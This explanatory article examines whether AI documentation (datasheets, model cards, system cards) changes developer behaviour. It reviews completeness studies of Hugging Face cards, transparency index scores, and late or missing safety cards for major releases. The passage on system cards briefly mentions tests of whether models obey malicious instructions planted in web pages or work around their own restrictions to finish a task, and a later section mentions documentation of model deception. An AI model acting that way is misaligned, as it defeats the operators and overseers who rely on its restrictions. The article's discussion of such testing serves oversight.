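# Do dataset and model documentation practices change developer behaviour?

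## What are datasheets, model cards and system cards, and how are they meant to change behaviour?

Datasheets, model cards and system cards are documents in which the developers of datasets and AI systems record what they built, how they tested it and where others should not use it. A dataset is a collection of examples, such as labelled photographs or comments from web forums. A model is a program produced by training software on such examples. One team publishes a dataset, outside developers train models on it, and others build those models into hiring tools or medical software. These later developers, known as downstream users, seldom know where the data came from or who the model was tested on, and documentation is the usual way to tell them.

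The people who proposed these documents also hoped that having to write them would make developers more careful. Both purposes depend on documentation changing behaviour, but there are many more proposals for documentation than studies of whether it works.

### Origins, and what goes into each document

In the electronics industry, every component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) proposed the same for data in *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated as a draft in March 2018 and published in final form in 2021. They worried about developers who unknowingly build on bad data. Commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to 33% of darker-skinned women. Amazon had abandoned a hiring system that amplified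 the technology industry's gender bias.

The datasheet proposed by Gebru and colleagues is a long list of questions in seven groups, which follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. The questions include "Did the individuals in question consent to the collection and use of their data?", "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" and one about who collected the data and how much they were paid. The researchers tested the list with product teams at two large American technology companies and found that teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped under one heading, so they removed the heading and moved the questions into the other groups. They also reworded questions that teams could answer with just a yes or no.

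Model cards came out of Google a few months later. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) asked developers to write one or two pages under nine headings, including intended use, training data, ethical considerations and caveats. They also asked developers to name out-of-scope uses and answer prompts such as "What risks may be present in model usage?" Their central proposal was to break test results down by group (age, sex, skin type) and by combinations of groups, because an average can hide a failure. In their sample card, for a program that detects smiles, the "smiling" labels were wrong far more often for older men than for other people.

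Their other sample card covers a program that scores online comments for toxicity. Its first version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and some users discovered this after release. The fifth version did much better. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a card at launch might have led the team to find such faults sooner. That is plausible, but it is a guess about what would have happened otherwise, and the evidence on documentation has to test such guesses. They expected a card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that the model's foreseeable benefits outweighed its foreseeable risks, so the decision to release would come before the card.

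System cards document the product around a model as well as the model itself. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea.

Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a pilot card for the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed. Several models and some ordinary software produce that ranking together, and the same image classifier may do one job in a filter for harmful content and another in a recommender. A separate card for each model would not show how the parts work together or what each model does in a particular system. Meta hoped that both experts and ordinary users would understand the system card.

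The large AI companies soon began using the name "system card" differently. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 system card* (2023), for an image generator, describes the company's tests for key risks, its safeguards, and its "red teaming", in which outside experts try to provoke bad behaviour. System cards have since grown longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages, at least a hundred times the length Mitchell and colleagues had in mind for a model card. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on it, calls it a "200+ page model card", so the distinction between the two terms has blurred.

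Companies largely choose what goes into their system cards. The tests they report are meant to show, for example, whether a model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, whether it will follow malicious instructions planted in a web page, and whether it works around its own restrictions to finish a task. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same week, also covers the safeguards on the model's use inside the company. Within three weeks of release, OpenAI had used the card's change log to record corrected scores on a health test it had run with the wrong settings.

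### Four routes to better conduct

The fullest account of how documentation might change behaviour is *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, by Winecoff and Bogen (2024), two researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit organisation in Washington. They reviewed 51 publications, of which 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 reported empirical studies (some did both). They found four "theories of change", or routes by which documentation might lead to better conduct.

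Documentation can inform downstream users. If it describes the patients in a medical dataset, a team can see whether its own patients differ. A team that learns the people in a dataset never consented to its use can avoid training a model that company policy will later forbid it to deploy.

Documentation can also help teams communicate. No single group oversees every stage of building an AI system, and a shared document gives engineers, designers and compliance staff something to debate. Practitioners often skim the document and then ask for a meeting, but it has still helped if it leads them to ask better questions. This requires access to the people who wrote it. A company that builds on another company's model usually can't contact them and has to rely on the document alone.

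A more ambitious hope is that documentation prompts ethical reflection, both in readers who see a warning and in authors who have to write one. Documentation may also improve development and governance more generally. Developers who must justify a choice may choose more carefully. A record of failed approaches saves the next team from repeating them, and documentation gives auditors something to check a company's claims against. If documenting a system helps a team find a fault before release, the fault is also easier to fix properly than it would be in a running product, where engineers may have to settle for a quick patch.

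These are hypotheses. Winecoff and Bogen describe the direct evidence that documentation improves governance outcomes as "limited", and their list of publications supports this. Of the 37 frameworks in the list, 26 were tested only by a feasibility analysis, in which somebody filled in the form for a real or hypothetical dataset or system, and four were not tested at all. The 26 include the original proposals for datasheets and model cards. A feasibility analysis shows that a person can complete the form, but not what anyone does afterwards. The empirical studies mostly looked at practice at a single moment, so they could not follow changes in a team's habits. The review is also limited because Winecoff and Bogen picked publications for relevance and did not attempt an exhaustive search.

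### Five conditions

A document can change what a downstream user does only if somebody writes it, it is complete and accurate, and the user reads it and acts on it.

One of these conditions can hold while another fails. Public model cards often exist but lack test results, so they meet the first condition but not the second. A complete document can also be inaccurate. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. Accuracy is even harder to check in system cards, because outsiders cannot repeat many of the tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. A reader may also understand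 a warning but be unable to act on it because they have no say over the product or its deadline.

Documentation changes behaviour only if all five conditions hold, which may be uncommon even if each condition usually holds. As a hypothetical example, if each condition holds in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones hold, all five hold in only about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A high count of published cards is therefore weak evidence of changed behaviour.

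Documentation can change behaviour even if nobody reads it, provided that writing it changes what the author does. Gebru and colleagues built their proposal around this possibility. They want dataset creators to read every question before collecting any data, while the plan can still change, and they oppose automating the process because creators would no longer have to think through the answers. For example, a developer might find no good answer to the question about consent and collect the data differently, which is a benefit even if nobody else reads the datasheet.

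Whether a company should automate its documentation depends on which of the two effects it wants. Automation saves time and keeps the facts up to date, which makes it attractive if the aim is to inform readers, and practitioners who complain of having too little time for documentation often ask for it. But if the value comes from making the writer reflect, automation removes that benefit.

### What different kinds of study can show

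Researchers have mostly studied the documents themselves, since these are public and plentiful. An artifact study examines published documents without observing the people who write or read them. For example, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable the reporting was. Artifact studies can count documents and measure the completion rate, which is the share of documents in which a given section has anything in it. With outside information, they can sometimes check accuracy. They cannot show whether anyone read a document, and they reveal little about whether writing it made the author reflect. A datasheet written hastily the night before release may look much like one that reshaped the project.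 Artifact studies also miss cases where a datasheet's questions lead a team to drop a dataset, because no datasheet is then published.

Interviews and workplace observation can reveal things that artifact studies miss. A developer can explain why a section was left blank, or recall a meeting where a draft card changed someone's mind. But people misremember and may give answers that make them look good, and those who agree to talk about documentation probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Interviews also cannot show what the same team would have done without the document.

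In laboratory studies, researchers give a datasheet to some participants and not to others, ideally at random, then set everyone the same task. A difference between the groups is then good evidence that the datasheet caused it. But participants have the document in front of them and an experimenter waiting for their answer, while developers at work have many other demands on their attention and a product to ship. These studies can therefore show how documentation affects people who read it, but not how many developers would read it.

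In an intervention study, researchers change something outside the laboratory, for instance by adding cards to models that lacked them, and compare the outcomes with those of a group they left alone. This kind of study comes closest to showing whether documentation changes behaviour, provided that the two groups were alike to begin with.

If models with thorough cards attract more downloads on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models and datasets, there are several possible explanations. The card may persuade people to choose the model, a model's popularity may give its makers a reason to write a better card, or a well-funded laboratory may have the resources to produce both a good model and a good card. Only in the first case would adding a card to an obscure model win it users. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of some 32,000 model cards, reports a "moderate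 effect" of cards on downloads. To establish an effect, researchers have to add cards to some models, leave comparable models unchanged and track downloads of both over the same weeks. Even then, download counts can't distinguish people who followed the card's list of unsuitable uses from people who never read it.

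## How often are public dataset and model cards written, and what do they leave out?

A developer can upload a model to Hugging Face without writing a card, which leaves the model's page blank. *What's documented in AI?* counted 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022, of which 32,111 (42.8%) had a card. The paper also gives the share as 44.2%, which doesn't match its own counts. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

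Three months earlier, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) had made a similar count, excluding empty cards, in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*. They found cards for 39.6% of 55,280 models and 28.5% of 6,758 datasets.

### What model cards contain

*What's documented in AI?* got its section-by-section figures from a program that searched each card for keywords associated with the sections Hugging Face recommends. A mention of CO2, for example, counted as evidence of a section on environmental impact. The figures varied widely between sections.

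| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

These shares are of models with cards. Among all models, only about 7% had a limitations section. The gap between sections was widening, as training sections became more common from week to week and limitations and evaluation sections became rarer.

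Even a completed section may not contain what a downstream user needs. The researchers used software to group sentences by topic, and such software makes mistakes, so the percentages here are rough. The training data was described in 32.7% of training sections, or roughly a quarter of all cards, while 39.5% of training sections listed technical settings, such as the number of passes through the data. Only 26.9% of evaluation sections gave results, or about 4% of all cards. Those results were mostly single scores for a whole test set, although Mitchell and colleagues had proposed model cards largely so that developers would report results for separate groups of people. Of the sections on uses, 8.1% mentioned a use to avoid.

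Of the 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 (about 85%) contained standard text from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two tools that build a model and write part of its card. The developers of those models may never have considered carbon emissions. Excluding those cards leaves 97, or 0.3% of all the cards studied.

A keyword search can show whether a section is present, but it doesn't measure the section's quality. It can also count a heading followed by "More information needed" as a completed section, or miss a serious flaw described under an unusual heading. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face cards and the documentation of five leading companies' models. Information about usage alone appeared under 97 different names.

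Reading the cards by hand avoids some of these errors, but the sample is much smaller. In a study by Lang Oreamuno and colleagues, two researchers read 378 randomly chosen model cards and checked whether the text under each heading matched it. About half of the cards (52.4%) had a heading for intended use, but 31% of all cards had nothing under that heading, so only about a fifth had any text there. Similarly, 57.7% had a heading for training data, and 30.2% of all cards had that heading but left it empty.

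Only one card in the sample (0.3%) had ethical considerations, and only one had caveats and recommendations. Both figures are far below the 17.4% that the keyword search found for limitations, probably in part because the readers sorted text by heading, and a developer may mention a limitation while describing the intended use. One of the cards that covered neither subject was for a model that writes tweets in the style of Mike Pence, the former US vice president. Its developer could have warned against an obvious misuse.

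### Training data, bias and licences

Developers can also tag a model with short labels that software can read. Pepe, Nardone and colleagues collected the tags of 159,132 models in February 2023 for *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?* (2024). About 14% of the models had a tag identifying a training dataset, and 32% had one identifying a licence, the legal terms on which others may use the model.

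Tags understate what developers disclose, because some developers name their training data only in the text of the card. The researchers therefore read the cards of 389 models, choosing the most downloaded of each type. Of these, 226 (58%) named at least some training data, and only 143 of the 226 also used the tag. (A summary in the paper gives 61%, which again doesn't match the counts.) Some named datasets aren't public. The card for one version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, names WebText, a 40-gigabyte collection of text that OpenAI never released.

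Descriptions of bias were much rarer, appearing in only 72 of the 389 cards (18%), even though these were among the most used models on the site. Some were short and very useful. One card, for a model that labels text as positive or negative, gives the example of a sentence saying where a film was shot. The model gives a probability of 0.89 that the sentence is positive if the country is France, and 0.08 if it is Afghanistan. A developer who reads this knows what to test before using the model on film reviews, which they wouldn't learn from a general statement that a model "may be biased".

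In the other 317 cards, a blank section could mean that the developer never tested for bias, or that they tested and didn't write up the results. The blanks therefore don't show that developers were hiding something.

### Datasets

Hugging Face also recommends a format for dataset cards, the descriptions shown on a dataset's page. It has five sections and is shorter than the datasheet that Gebru and colleagues proposed. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Of these, 58.2% had a card file, but 6,578 of the files were empty, which left 7,433 datasets (30.9%) with any text. The documented datasets drew 95.0% of downloads.

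Cards for popular datasets were much more likely to be complete. Among cards with text, 86.0% of those for the 100 most downloaded datasets had all five sections complete, compared with 7.9% of those for datasets with no downloads.

The 86.0% figure doesn't account for the length of the sections. In those same 100 cards, the description of the dataset took up 36.2% of the text and its structure another 33.6%, while "Considerations for Using the Data", the section for social impact, biases and other limitations, took up 2.1%. The program that Yang and colleagues used only checked whether any text followed each section title, so one sentence on bias counted as much as a page. A third of dataset cards also had a section on how to use the data, which the recommended format didn't ask for, so developers were evidently willing to write more than the format required when the subject was practical.

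Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read 321 dataset cards and found the same imbalance. About two-thirds had something in the sections on description and structure, but only 17% had anything on how the dataset was made and 9% on considerations in using it. Only 12% identified the people who labelled the data.

The most detailed study of what dataset pages leave out is *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025), which examined 25 popular datasets from each of four repositories: Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository. The work first appeared at a conference in 2023, so its data are older than the 2025 date suggests. The researchers turned the datasheet's questions, with some additions, into a list of yes-or-no items. A dataset scored 1 on an item if the information was available, 0 if it wasn't, and nothing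 if the item didn't apply. The average for an item is therefore the share of applicable datasets that provide the information. The researchers looked only at the page where a user downloads the data, so details in a separate academic paper didn't count.

Very few datasets had more than half of the information. The best-documented items were the tasks people had already used the dataset for (0.95), a description of its contents (0.92) and the number of examples in it (0.90). Several of the questions Gebru and colleagues cared about most were among the least documented. Eight of the 100 pages had information about the people who collected the data and their pay, and two named uses that the dataset was not suitable for. Of the 38 datasets that contained data about people, two had information on consent. None of the 100 had an analysis of how the dataset might affect the people in it, or an erratum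 (a notice of mistakes corrected since publication).

Developers can fill in the most commonly completed sections from memory or by looking at the file. To say what a dataset is unsuitable for, they have to imagine how someone else's project might go wrong, which is the kind of reflection Gebru and colleagues wanted the questions to prompt. Some developers may reflect this way without writing it down, but the public pages contain little evidence of it.

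Rondina and colleagues also found that a repository's design affects what people disclose. Every dataset from OpenML and UC Irvine stated a licence, compared with 68% on Kaggle and 48% on Hugging Face. All 25 OpenML datasets had information on missing values, and none of those on Hugging Face did. The researchers attribute such differences to the fields built into each site's pages, since information tends to be present when a site has a place for it. The four sites differ in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive, and it is strongest for simple facts. A site can require a licence or count missing values automatically, but people could easily fill a box marked "uses to avoid" with standard phrases.

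### Counts since 2024

Hugging Face is much larger now than when these studies were done, but newer counts give little reason to think that its documentation has improved. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues examined 456,545 models that were ready for use in June 2024. They found some form of evaluation for 15.9%, a discussion of risks or limitations for 2.2%, carbon emissions for 0.7%, and all three for about 0.1%.

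The figure of 2.2% doesn't prove that limitations sections have become rarer since 2022, when about 7% of all models had one. Chakraborti and colleagues say their figure is lower because they removed placeholder text such as "More information needed", which some software inserts automatically. Evaluation information appears to have become more common, rising from between 6% and 7% of all models to 15.9%, but this comparison is unreliable too, because the newer study also drew on machine-readable data and excluded models that weren't ready for use.

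The study shows more clearly which developers write about risk. In a smaller group of 7,092 models with fuller records, models whose developers reported an evaluation had about two and a half times the odds of also having their risks discussed, after adjustment for factors such as model size and popularity. Testing a model probably teaches its developer about its faults, though careful developers may simply be more likely both to test their models and to discuss risks.

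The pattern was different among 789 models that competed on a public leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores on standard tests. Models with higher scores were less likely to come with a discussion of risks, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about half the odds. Companies were also less likely than other developers to discuss risks. Developers get no credit on a leaderboard for a good card, which may explain the result, but the study can't show that competition caused the omissions.

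Licences have become somewhat more common. In July 2024, Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain*, found a machine-readable licence for 37.8% of 760,460 models, compared with the 32% that Pepe and colleagues had found 17 months earlier. For datasets the share was 27.6%. The researchers checked whether they were missing licences stated elsewhere by reading the cards of the 100 most downloaded models that had no licence tag. Only 16 had a licence anywhere, and for nine of those a reader had to follow a link to another site. (Whether a stated licence is the right one is a separate problem.)

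Stalnaker and colleagues also found gaps even in large companies' documentation. An OpenAI model that matches images with text had 5.8 million downloads but an almost empty card. Two Microsoft models that read text from images had cards, but according to a note on one of them, Hugging Face staff wrote it because the Microsoft team hadn't.

The largest recent count starts from 2,942,466 models, about 39 times as many as in October 2022. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads and ran each through a tool that produces an "AI bill of materials", a standard machine-readable list of what went into a model. The basic fields that identify the model were always complete, but limitations, responsible use, environmental impact and even a meaningful description of the model were often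 thin or missing. The tool may have overlooked some information that developers had written in ordinary prose. Still, abandoned uploads can't explain the gaps, because people were downloading all of these models.

Small samples from 2025 look much better. Mamirov and colleagues graded 100 Hugging Face cards on whether they covered each of 11 subjects in detail, only mentioned it, or left it out. More than 90% covered the model's design, its test scores and the computing power it needs. About 65% addressed safety testing and about 60% addressed bias, although often superficially, and only about 20% included anything on how the model reaches its answers. They write that coverage of safety-related subjects often falls below 50%, but the 20% figure is the only one given in their text that does.

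Over 90% of the 100 cards report test scores, about six times the share of cards that had evaluation sections in the 2022 census. Improvement over time is unlikely to explain much of the difference, since Chakraborti and colleagues found evaluations for only 15.9% of models in 2024. More likely, the 100 cards, which cover a range of model types and sizes, are far better than the average card on the site.

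*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with a list of 43 ethical requirements, drawn mostly from published guidelines on AI. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models that were trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. All ten discussed the quality of the training data, the testing or the results. Four of the five praised cards assessed the risks of using the model, but only two of the five trending ones did. Fairness, explanations of the model's output and the user's ability to stay in control received little attention, and the cards rarely explained how the developer had protected the privacy of people in the data. Ten cards are too few for meaningful percentages, but ordinary cards probably leave out more, because half of these were chosen for their quality.

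Users may not be pressing developers to fill these gaps. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sorted 662 Hugging Face discussion threads about 38 popular models by topic. Documentation and example code came up 72 times, while bias and content moderation came up four times. People who post in these forums mostly want to get a model running, and someone who rejected a model over its bias might never post. Even so, a developer who set priorities from these threads would improve the installation instructions before writing about limitations.

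### Why popular models give a different picture

Depending on the study, the share of models or cards that discuss risks, limitations or bias is anything from 2% to 60%.

| Source | Date of data | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues | June 2024 | Risks or limitations, in 456,545 models ready for use | 2.2% |
| *What's documented in AI?* | October 2022 | Limitations, in 32,111 cards | 17.4% |
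| Pepe and colleagues | February 2023 | Bias, in 389 of the most downloaded models | 18% |
| *What's documented in AI?* | October 2022 | Limitations, in the cards of the 100 most downloaded models | 39% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 2025 | Bias and fairness, in 100 cards | about 60% |

The researchers used different definitions and counted with different strictness, but much of the spread in their results comes from which models they included, because use of the site is extremely uneven. More than half of the 159,132 models that Pepe and colleagues collected had no downloads. Yang and colleagues found that 82 datasets accounted for 80% of dataset downloads.

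Many of the unused models were probably never meant for anyone else. Stalnaker and colleagues' collection includes 3,900 models called "test", 1,727 called "my_awesome_model", and 5,660 that share the name of what looks like a beginner's exercise, in which a program learns to land a spacecraft in a simple game. Leaving the limitations section out of a student's exercise harms nobody, but a count of the whole repository gives that exercise the same weight as a model with millions of downloads. The completion rate can therefore fall as more exercises are uploaded, even if every serious developer writes better cards.

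Counts of the whole repository therefore describe the habits of people who upload models, most of whom work alone. Samples of popular models better show what downstream users see when they choose a model. But popular models tend to come from organisations with the staff to write a card, so these samples show little about what a small team would do. A good card may also help make a model popular, which one experiment tested by adding cards to 42 models. And downloads are only a rough measure of use. Pepe and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect match, between a model's downloads and the number of public software projects that used it. A model with few downloads may still end up in a product that affects many people.

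Model cards include technical facts much more often than warnings, both in the repository as a whole and among the most used models. The choice of sample changes the percentages much more than this order. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards in 2022, 81% of the cards described the training, but about six in ten had no limitations section. Unused uploads can explain why so many pages are blank, but not why so many cards for popular models lacked this section.

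## How much do leading AI companies disclose, and do they publish on time?

Most companies that make the most widely used AI models leave basic facts out of their documentation, and some have released important models weeks before the documentation or without any. The companies behind these models have staff who could write it, and several have promised governments that they will publish safety reports on their major models.

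### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

Foundation models are large general-purpose models that others adapt to many tasks. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other American universities have scored the companies that make them on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 indicators on what went into a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses it and how the company enforces its rules.

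Companies earn points for disclosing information, whatever it reveals. A company that discloses that it pays its data workers badly gets the same point as one that pays them well, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe or that its maker behaves responsibly.

Two researchers score each item separately, then settle their differences. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 judgements. Each company then gets a chance to correct the draft or add to it, and this step raised scores by almost ten points on average that year.

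The average score was 37 for ten companies in 2023, 58 for 14 companies in 2024, and 40.69 (given as 40 in the paper's abstract) for 13 companies in 2025. IBM came first in 2025 with 95, the highest score in any edition. Writer came second with 72 and AI21 Labs third with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

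The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information than consumers do because they take on some of a model's risk when they build on it.

Disclosure also varied by topic, and companies were most secretive about their training data.

| Topic | Average share of indicators met, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% |
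| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26% |
| Customers, products and wider impact | 29% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| Safeguards for downstream use | 75% |

Eight of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the size, languages or subject matter of their training data and gave no outsider access to it. Ten disclosed nothing about the energy use, carbon emissions or water use of training. No company reported how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure performance, even though such overlap inflates scores. Developers on Hugging Face similarly omit facts about data and risk more often than facts that help someone use the model.

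### Did disclosure decline in 2025?

The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but much of the fall comes from changes in which companies the index covers. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered for the first time in 2025 and averaged 21.5 points, while five of the 2024 companies dropped out. For the nine companies scored in both years, the published changes imply an average fall of only five or six points.

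The indicators also changed. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the rest were revised. Several became stricter. For example, companies could once earn a point by loosely describing what their model could do, but in 2025 they had to list the abilities they had specifically trained it to have.

Anthropic and Mistral filed their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to search for public information about them, which probably lowered their scores. Companies that filed reports in 2025 averaged 54 points and the others 25, partly because a report can include facts that a company has never published. Mistral's score fell the most, by 37 points, but it had also switched from a downloadable flagship model to a closed one.

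Some companies, however, stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and gave figures for computing power, energy and carbon emissions. It gave none of these figures for its 2025 model. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Meta had disclosed how many chips it used for an earlier model, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours of use. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

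Seven of the nine companies scored lower than in 2024, while IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16. So scores did fall at several large companies, but by much less than the drop in the average suggests.

### Does outside scoring make companies disclose more?

The 2024 edition is some of the better evidence that outsiders can change what companies publish. In 2023 the researchers scored only information that was already public. In 2024 they asked 19 companies to report on all 100 indicators, and 14 did. These companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company scored in both years published something new. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information accounted for about half of their points. Several companies disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used.

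The request almost certainly caused most of these disclosures, because the companies made them in reports written for the researchers. But the researchers had no comparable group of companies that they didn't ask. They also gave companies a list of questions, months of discussion and the prospect of a public ranking together, so it's impossible to tell from the results which of these mattered.

Companies can also disclose more without developing models more carefully. Some disclosed more by clarifying that they used no human labour to create training data, which required no change in practice. Wan and colleagues do report that companies developed internal processes to prepare their reports, but this changed only how they handle disclosure.

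Sixteen companies promised the US government that they would protect their models from theft, but one study found that by the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their security measures, some because the researchers had asked.

The gains of 2024 didn't last, partly because each new model needs its own disclosures. A company has to decide again with each release whether to publish its training data or energy use, and it has little to lose by stopping. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to file reports in 2025, down from 74%. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company told the researchers that it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another that its team was too busy. A third thought this kind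 of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest scorers also sell to businesses.

Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, and these have probably grown stronger. Copyright lawsuits make it risky to name sources of training data. Google argued that exact figures for computing power could help competitors, and perhaps attackers, work out its methods. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary.

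A ranking seems to put limited pressure on the largest companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished between fourth and ninth in 2025, and Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. IBM, which advertises its models as trustworthy, raised its score from 64 to 95. Outside scoring may work best on companies that already see a benefit in being open.

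### Why the AI Transparency Atlas gives different scores

Mamirov and colleagues also scored the documentation of 50 models from large and small companies. Their software searched the web for information on each subject, and three language models voted on how thoroughly the company had covered it. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80% of the available points, while most providers scored below 60%.

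The largest losses were for deceptive behaviour by the model (148 points), hallucinations (made-up facts, 124 points) and child safety (116 points). Each subject was worth 200 points in total, four for each of the 50 models, so the models together missed about three-quarters of the credit for deception and more than half for the other two.

xAI earned about 80% here but only 14 out of 100 in the Transparency Index. The index judged Grok 3, whereas the documents that Mamirov and colleagues reviewed included a card for the later Grok 4.1. Their scheme also gives 45% of the points to safety tests and critical risks and only 20% to data, hardware, software and energy. In the index, about a third of the points depend on what went into the model. A company that describes its safety tests at length but keeps its training data secret can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other.

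The Atlas scores are probably less reliable, because language models did the grading. Wan and colleagues used a similar search program in their own research. It found facts that people had missed but also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts had to check the results.

### Which major releases had late, thin or missing cards?

People start using a new model on the day it comes out, so a card that appears weeks later can't inform their decision to adopt it. In the 2025 index, only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) met the indicator for testing a model's risks before release and publishing the results at release. Twelve published tests of what their models could do, which also help to sell the models.

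Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025. It had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish safety reports on its most powerful models, and had made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. On 2 April a spokesperson told reporters that the documentation was "forthcoming", according to Nolan and Kahn (2025) in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the release.

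That first card was six pages long and left a fuller account of dangerous capabilities for later. According to Google's updated card of 9 May, the model had reached the company's early-warning threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks, but not the level at which Google thinks a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm. A business that adopted the model in March would have had good reason to want that information.

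Google called any suggestion that it had broken its promises "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). It said that the model was still a preview and that a detailed technical report would follow once the final version was available. The final version came out on 17 June, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page, and the detailed report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), appeared later that month.

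Whether the detailed report was late therefore depends on what counts as a release. It came out less than two weeks after the final version, but about three months after the public could first use the model. Google was promoting the "preview" to American college students in April. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing the company of a breach of trust and asking it to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

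In posts quoted by Kahn and Nolan, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology wrote that Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or might have held back the results. Google said it had tested the model beforehand. According to the card of 9 May, tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had already made Google confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. Google may therefore not have thought it needed a full set of results for the new model before releasing it.

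OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". Its reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many tests. OpenAI's reason is consistent with the White House promise, which covered only models more powerful than the best then available. But OpenAI's announcement compared GPT-4.1 with the older GPT-4o, for which it had published safety tests, and said that paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. A developer switching from GPT-4o had no way of knowing whether the more capable model was also riskier.

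When OpenAI later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it opened a web page for its safety results and promised to publish them more often, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had launched Deep Research, a tool that compiles reports from the web, weeks before publishing its card. Meta published a card for Llama 4, but critics found it as lacking in detail as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

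xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 (Axios, *xAI debuts Grok 4*, 2025). A week later, it had still not published a system card (Nolan, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025). xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* describes it as the company's first model card.

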